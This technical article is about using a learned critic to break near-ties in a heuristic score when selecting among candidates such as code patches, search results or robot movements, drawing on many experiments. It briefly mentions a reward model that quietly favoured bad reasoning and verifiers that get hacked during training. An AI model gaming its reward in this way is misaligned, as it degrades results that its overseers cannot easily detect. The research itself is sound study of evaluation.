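When the chess program Stockfish added a neural network in 2020, it used something more like a near-tie rule. The network evaluated only fairly balanced positions. The older hand-written formula handled lopsided ones, because it was faster and precision matters less there. Version 16.1, released in 2024, removed the formula but kept the split, using a second, smaller network for easily decided positions.

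Both programs evaluate huge numbers of positions during a search, which can correct some errors that a single choice between patches can't. Their developers could also measure true value easily by playing more games. Few developers of coding agents can test a new weight on thousands of decisions with known outcomes.

### What separates the two groups

How accurate the critic is on the actual pool, compared with the heuristic, explains most of the difference between these results. Ichihara and colleagues test this most clearly, because they used the same similarity heuristic with five critics on three sets of prompts. They compared each method's pick with the critic's own favourite and counted a tie as half a win, so a win rate of 50% means the method did no better than the critic alone. The table groups their 15 comparisons by how closely the critic followed Eurus.

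| Critic's correlation with true value | Comparisons | Heuristic alone against critic alone | Hybrid against critic alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.09 and 0.14 | 2 | 57.4% and 50.7% | 62.2% and 57.1% |
| 0.29 to 0.39 | 9 | 36.0% to 42.8% | 49.0% to 52.5% |
| 0.50 | 1 | 33.2% | 50.1% |
| 0.60 to 0.75 | 3 | 6.1% to 14.8% | 49.9% |

The hybrid had a large advantage over the critic only in the two cases where the critic was very weak, which were also the only cases where the heuristic alone beat the critic. With the most accurate critic, the heuristic lost at least 85% of the time, and adding it made no difference. In the cases between these extremes, most of the gaps are small enough to be chance, since each comparison covers about 800 to 1,000 prompts.

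The weakest critic, SHP-Large on harmlessness, was slightly worse than random. A randomly chosen answer beat the one it ranked highest 52.7% of the time. But the hybrid that included this critic had a higher win rate than the heuristic alone, 62.2% against 57.4%. The study didn't compare the hybrid and the heuristic directly, but the result fits the earlier calculation, in which even a weak critic helps at a small enough weight.

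These results depend on Eurus, a reward model that makes mistakes. A critic that shares Eurus's biases would look more accurate than it is, and the heuristic would look less useful.

The heuristic's accuracy matters just as much. Strozzi varied it by changing the number of examples a program had to pass. The table shows the share of tasks solved without the critic and with a perfect choice from the same pool. The difference between the two is the largest gain any critic could provide.

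| Examples to pass | Solved without the critic | Perfect choice | Most a critic could add |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.5% | 31.0% | 13.5 points |
| 2 | 31.5% | 46.0% | 14.5 points |
| 3 | 35.0% | 46.0% | 11.0 points |
| 5 | 49.5% | 52.5% | 3.0 points |

Strozzi ran the main experiment with two examples because this gave the critic the most room to improve the results. With five examples, even a perfect critic would have added less than a third of the 9.1 points that the real critic added with two.

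A critic can choose better from the same candidates when it has better information. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* tested this on a fixed pool of patches from Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model. When the pairwise critic could read the rest of the project's code, its accuracy on pairs of right and wrong patches rose from 54% to 59%, counting ties as half right. The share of tasks solved rose from 67.0% to 69.6%, while perfect selection would have solved 79.2%. The critic's share of the gain available from perfect selection therefore rose from 24% to 40%.

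Several of the successful critics were trained on candidates like the ones they later judged. Strozzi trained the critic on the generator's own programs, labelled by whether they worked on hidden examples. Gao and Zhang trained their household critic on the agent's own play. Zeng and colleagues trained theirs on mistakes that the generator rated as plausible, the cases where a critic is most useful to a hybrid. By contrast, the success-only critic that Wang and colleagues tested helped with patches from one Claude model but did worse than chance on patches from another.

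A weight that worked in one system is therefore a poor guide for another, and sometimes even for the same critic on a new task. For PairRM, another critic that Ichihara and colleagues tested, the tuned value of λ was 0.05 on two sets of prompts and 10,000 on the third. Part of this difference is noise, since PairRM's hybrid never won more than 50.7% of comparisons with the critic alone, which left almost no basis for telling a good weight from a bad one.

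## How can a critic do harm while only breaking ties?

The λB bound limits losses only as measured in the heuristic's points. If the heuristic misses something important, a critic can therefore do harm without a single override. Small losses can also add up over many decisions. The heuristic itself can be wrong about the candidates it rates clearly better.

### What equal scores can hide

Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, gave six coding agents 450 tasks built around 150 real security flaws. The instructions described what the code should do but never mentioned security. Hidden tests checked function and security separately. The agents passed the functional tests on 73.6% to 91.3% of tasks, but the best wrote code that was both functional and secure on only 25.1%.

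In one task, the agents had to rebuild a Java service that imports uploaded archives. Kimi-K3's version passed all 14 functional tests but failed all four security tests, because its file parser would create any type of object specified in an uploaded file. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol used a safer parser setting and passed both sets of tests.

A heuristic that counts functional tests scores these three versions equally. If the critic prefers Kimi-K3's version, the system ships a security hole even though the critic never overrode the heuristic. Giving the critic a smaller weight doesn't help, because any weight above zero decides an exact tie. Choices like this may be common. At least one agent wrote working, secure code on 198 of the tasks, but all six did so on only 19.

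In the normal model from earlier, if the heuristic's correlation with true value is 0.6, the true values of tied candidates still vary 80% as much as those of the whole pool. A critic that always prefers the worst of five tied candidates then picks one that is 0.93 of the whole pool's standard deviations below their average. This loss is larger than the 0.70 gained by using the heuristic to choose from an ordinary pool of five. If the critic's correlation with true value among the tied candidates is −0.3, the loss is 0.28.

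The bias can also be hard to notice. In experiments with mathematical reasoning, a reward model that imitated a weaker model's judgement but slightly favoured bad reasoning could lower the share of correct solutions without making the solutions look worse to the weaker model.

Choosing at random among tied candidates gives their average true value, so a critic does harm if its choices are worse than that on average, and is useless if they only match it. *IRPM* (2026), which trains language models to grade answers, uses the same baseline when it counts a tied pair as half right.

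A developer could test the critic in a working system by letting it settle a randomly chosen half of the near-ties and settling the rest at random. If about half of the tied candidates are good, each half needs roughly 1,600 decisions for an 80% chance of detecting a five-percentage-point difference in success rate. Comparing the critic's pick with a random pick from the same pool can reduce that number, because it removes the variation caused by some problems being harder than others.

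Some organisations draw lots as a permanent policy. *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) describes how research funders have used partial lotteries since 2013, when New Zealand's Health Research Council adopted one. Funders typically accept the best proposals, reject the worst and draw lots among the rest.

At the edges of the middle group, as at the edges of a tolerance band, a small change in score can sharply change a candidate's chances. In real peer-review data, *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection* (2026) found that changing one review by one point could change a proposal's chance of selection by more than 0.3. It proposes a lottery in which the chances change gradually with the scores. But any lottery discards whatever useful information the critic's scores carry about the tied candidates.

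### When near-ties contain most of the mistakes

In a study of document search, most of the failures occurred in near-ties. A developer who assumes that little depends on near-ties may accept a poor tie-breaker.

Bian, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Is Not Position*, used pairs of nearly identical passages that differ in a decisive detail, such as a negation, so that only one fits the query. A language model ranked the top 20 passages by grading them from 0 to 4, and an older search score broke ties. This reverses the roles in our hybrid, where the learned critic breaks ties.

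| What settled the order of the pair | Cases | Correct | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different grades from the model | 1,814 | 91.9% | 147 |
| Older score, after equal grades | 738 | 48.6% | 379 |
| Older score, because the model's grades did not apply | 184 | 50.5% | 91 |

Ties made up 27% of the cases but 61% of the failures. The tie-breaker did no better than a coin toss, and the overall success rate was 77.4%. A perfect tie-breaker would have raised it to 91.3%, and one that was always wrong would have lowered it to 64.3%.

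In 571 of the 738 ties, the model gave both passages the top grade. Bian and colleagues also tried breaking ties with a ranker trained on similar pairs. The success rate rose to 78.5%, but the correct passage tended to appear further down the full list of results. Its average score, counting 1 for first place, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third and so on, fell from 0.751 to 0.715.

Ordinary searches probably produce fewer ties, because this benchmark consists of near-identical passages. But coarse grades can cause as many ties as near-identical passages do. *IdeaReward* (2026) compared automatic judges of research ideas and found that language models restricted to whole-number ratings often gave exact ties in more than 40–60% of comparisons.

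A finer heuristic leaves fewer ties for the critic to settle. The easiest way to get one is to average repeated grades. With eight gradings per answer, *IRPM* reduced its tie rate from 8.2% to 0.47%. But fewer ties don't necessarily mean better choices. If a model gives both passages a 4 because it overlooks a negation, averaging eight such grades won't correct the mistake. Bian and colleagues also point to earlier experiments in which extra rating levels didn't consistently improve ranking.

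### Crowding at the heuristic's ceiling

Ties become more common as the generator gets better at satisfying the heuristic. Suppose each of the five attempts in a pool has an independent 20% chance of passing every test. At least two attempts then tie for a perfect score in 26% of pools. If developers train the agent on similar tests until the chance is 90%, such ties occur in more than 99.9% of pools. The critic then decides nearly every submission, even though its weight hasn't changed.

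Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Save Your Saturated Data*, studied an extreme case in training. They used only mathematics problems that a language model had answered correctly eight times out of eight. Like HERO's, their training method compares answers to the same problem, so a pass-or-fail check teaches the model nothing when every answer passes. The method reinforces each answer according to

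(reward − group's average reward) ÷ group's standard deviation

Yang and colleagues tried adding a learned score, so that the reward became

check + λ × learned score

If every answer passes, the check adds the same amount to each reward, and that amount cancels out when we subtract the average. The weight λ then multiplies both the top and the bottom of the fraction, so it cancels too. On these problems, a weight of 0.001 gives the learned score as much influence as a weight of 1.

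The table shows the average score on eight benchmarks for two small models.

| Training method | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 28.2 | 35.8 |
| Check alone | 28.9 | 38.7 |
| Check plus reward model | 29.6 | 40.2 |
| Check plus judge of reasoning quality | 30.0 | 38.2 |
| Check plus judge of diversity | 28.0 | 35.1 |
| Check alone, with deliberately wrong answers added | 31.5 | 41.2 |

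Differences of about a point may be due to chance, but the choice of tie-breaker clearly mattered for the larger model. The diversity judge rewarded answers that took a different approach from the others, and training with it left both models slightly worse than before. The best method replaced two answers in each group with deliberately wrong ones, so the check could tell answers apart again. This wouldn't help a reranker, which needs to separate the correct answers from one another.

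In *Chasing the Tail*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) refined their heuristic, a rubric of weighted criteria for a good answer, to distinguish better among the top answers. Good and excellent answers can easily tie on a rubric, and their analysis suggests that over-optimisation comes mainly from errors among the highest-scoring answers. They therefore had a language model compare the two highest-scoring answers, identify what set them apart and add criteria to the rubric. They then repeated the process with the new rubric.

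They used the rubrics to train a small model and compared its answers with those of a stronger version. Refining the rubrics raised its win rate from 31.3% to 39.7% on general questions, from 21.7% to 34.4% on health and from 37.2% to 49.6% on finance. GPT-4.1 wrote the rubrics and judged the answers, so the gains may partly reflect its preferences. But the small model's score also rose, from 0.300 to 0.351, on a separate health benchmark whose criteria experts had checked.

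A learned scorer may still be the best available tie-breaker. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) studied models that explain their decisions, in a setting where researchers could compute exactly which reasons mattered. Checking only the decision was no better than chance at ranking faithful explanations above unfaithful ones, and it stopped providing a useful signal within a few training steps. A language-model judge preserved the correct ranking and did no harm.

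### Small losses add up

One choice can lose at most λB on the heuristic's scale, but an agent may make dozens of choices in a single task. Over T choices, the worst-case loss is TλB. Suppose an agent takes 50 steps, uses a 100-point heuristic and keeps λB at half a point. It could lose 25 points in total, for the following reasons:

1. At each step, the pick's heuristic score is at most λB below the best one available.
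2. The pick's score equals the reward from that step plus the best score available at the next step.
3. When we add up all T steps, the scores in between cancel. The total reward is therefore at least the best score at the start minus TλB.

The second line assumes that the heuristic correctly measures an option's long-run value, including everything that follows if the agent chooses well from then on. If each score can be off by ε, the worst case grows to T(2ε + λB). If the heuristic measures only the immediate result, even this limit doesn't hold, because giving up half a point could lead the agent into a dead end.

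Random mistakes rarely come close to the worst case. If the critic gains or loses a quarter of a point at random on each step, the total after 50 steps is typically a gain or loss of about two points. If a consistent bias makes it lose a quarter of a point on every step, the total loss is 12.5 points.

Planners that rank their goals have the same problem. In *Multi-Objective MDPs with Conditional Lexicographic Reward Preferences*, Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib (2015) designed one that can give up a limited amount of its main goal to improve a lesser one. For example, a driver might accept a slightly slower route to let the car drive itself for more of the way. In their model, each step's reward counts for γ times as much as the one before, where γ is less than 1. They proved that the total loss stays within δ if each step gives up at most (1 − γ)δ of long-run value. When γ is 0.99, a total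 limit of 10 points allows only 0.1 per step.

Miura, Wray and Zilberstein explain in *Heuristic Search for SSPs with Lexicographic Preferences over Multiple Costs* (2022) that giving every step an equal allowance for loss excludes too many actions and can produce plans much worse than the best one. They instead propose a single budget for the expected loss over the whole run.

In their example, one route has a cost of 0 on the main goal and 1 on the lesser goal, and the other has a cost of 1 on the main goal and 0 on the lesser goal. With a budget of 0.3, a planner that must commit to one route has to take the first. A planner that takes the second route 30% of the time stays within the budget on average and lowers the expected cost on the lesser goal from 1 to 0.7, but it incurs the full cost of 1 on the main goal in 30% of runs.

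An agent with a hybrid score can use a simpler budget. At each step, it subtracts the gap between the best heuristic score and the pick's heuristic score from the budget, and it stops using the critic when less than λB remains. In the 50-step example, a budget of 5 points reduces the worst-case loss from 25 points to 5. But exact ties use none of the budget, so a project's code can still deteriorate if a biased critic always picks the less readable of two patches that pass the same tests.

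### When the heuristic itself is wrong

Giving the heuristic priority can't correct its mistakes, and the second scorer may favour candidates that the heuristic has wrongly approved. Khattar and colleagues showed this with a simulated robot arm that handled objects near obstacles and human hands.

At each decision, a trained controller proposed up to 75 short movements. A physics simulator predicted the first five steps of each movement and scored it, giving equal weight to safety and progress on the task. Khattar and colleagues introduced one of three errors into the simulator: object positions were wrong by about 10 cm, the arm responded too weakly to commands, or it responded too strongly. An unaltered simulator provided the true results. Neither score was a learned critic, but the simulator's errors could mislead the selection in the same way as a critic's errors.

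On average across 60 test cases and the three errors, increasing the pool from one movement to 75 raised the share of runs completed safely from 43.8% to 47.0% and lowered the share with a safety violation from 10.3% to 9.1%. With an accurate simulator, the same increase brought these shares to 49.8% and 4.5%, so the errors removed most of the safety benefit. Results for some groups of tasks got worse as the pool grew. On the hardest tasks near people, with an arm that responded too strongly, safe completion fell from 82% with 30 movements to 70% with 75. Khattar and colleagues chose these groups after seeing the results, so they illustrate the danger but don't show how common it is.

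A system can still choose unsafe movements when it gives safety strict priority. Under this rule, it discards every movement that the simulator predicts to be unsafe and picks the remaining one with the most progress. Khattar and colleagues replayed saved decisions from the runs with misjudged positions, applying the rule to the first 5, 10, 30, 50 or 75 movements. It picked an actually unsafe movement in 95 decisions when given five movements, and in 161 when given 75.

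Some of the 66 additional mistakes could come from decisions that were counted only with the larger pool. In 268 decisions, none of the first five movements was predicted to be safe, so the rule chose nothing and the researchers left those decisions out. With 75 movements, the rule always chose one.

The results for the other two errors don't have this problem, because the number of decisions hardly changed with pool size. As the pool grew, these missed dangers rose from 17 to 50 with the weak response and from 16 to 42 with the strong one. These runs used the equally weighted score, but strict priority would have made the same choice in each of these cases. Runs with at least two missed dangers also became more common for all three errors.

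Khattar and colleagues tried two other remedies with 75 movements. The first was softer selection, like the version that HedgeTune tunes. The second combined softer selection with refitted weights for safety and progress. The table shows how each affected the results.

| Simulator error | Softer selection: completed safely | Softer selection: violations | Refitted weights: completed safely | Refitted weights: violations |
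|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misjudged positions | 44.5% → 45.8% | 9.8% → 8.2% | 45.5% → 47.7% | 8.5% → 9.2% |
| Response too weak | 48.7% → 53.0% | 7.8% → 5.2% | 54.2% → 48.8% | 3.2% → 5.1% |
| Response too strong | 47.8% → 52.2% | 9.5% → 7.2% | 52.3% → 53.9% | 5.4% → 4.4% |

Softer selection helped with all three errors, but no single setting was always best on both measures. The refitted weights helped clearly only when the arm responded too strongly. When positions were misjudged, the fitting process set the safety weight to zero, and violations rose.

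Tests for patches can also reject good candidates. In *Decided or Open?*, Nafis (2026) found an easy way to detect this. Language models often reproduce the developer's own fix word for word, and if that fix changes only the part of the code that the model replaces, the copy should pass every test. In an archive of patches for Defects4J, a collection of real Java bugs, 10.7% of these copies were recorded as failing. On bugs where both GPT-4 and a model called RepairLLaMA had produced copies, 33.5% of GPT-4's were recorded as failing, compared with 2.5% of RepairLLaMA's.

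Nafis also re-ran a random sample of other recorded failures from the models with the most failed copies. Of the 152 that gave a clear result, 147 failed again, so most of the records were right. Still, as in the earlier example of faulty tests, a critic that can only break near-ties couldn't select the correct copies that had been recorded as failures.

### Auditing near-tie choices

Independent audits can reveal mistakes that the two scorers share, but running more tests is often not enough. Suppose we compare the critic's picks with random picks in 100 near-ties. The picks differ in 40 cases, all 80 of those patches pass the existing tests, and nobody has reviewed them. Depending on which patches are correct, the critic's success rate could be up to 40 percentage points lower or higher than that of random picks.

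Nafis calculates this kind of range and calls a comparison open if the range includes zero. Suppose new tests show that 10 of the random picks and 4 of the critic's are wrong. The range narrows to between −30 and +36 points, so the comparison is still open. Further tests can never settle it, because they can only prove patches wrong, and the remaining patches might all be wrong, which would make the two methods equal. To show that the critic is better, somebody has to establish that some of its picks are correct, usually by reviewing them.

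In Nafis's data, existing labels and repeated tests settled none of 21 comparisons between ways of choosing among patches that pass all tests. Adding generated tests and human review settled 14, several by a fraction of a point. Almost 35 hours of testing could not settle another comparison, because no number of failures would have been enough. Re-running copies of the developer's fix settled it in less than an hour.

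Audits also need to include patches from the projects where the system will be used. A learned selector beat all 16 alternatives on Defects4J, but on two other benchmarks it did worse than picking the most frequently generated patch.

Reviewers can't always tell whether a patch is correct. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) describes an audit of 877 patches that had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified. Running all of the developers' tests showed that 68 were wrong, and generated tests revealed suspicious differences from the reference patch in 260. Reviewers examined 77 of the suspicious patches and judged 22 incorrect and 4 correct, but were uncertain about the other 51.

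An audit should record unlabelled patches as unknown. Nafis found that on Defects4J, the usual practice of counting them as wrong would have made the learned selector appear to win three comparisons that were still undecided.
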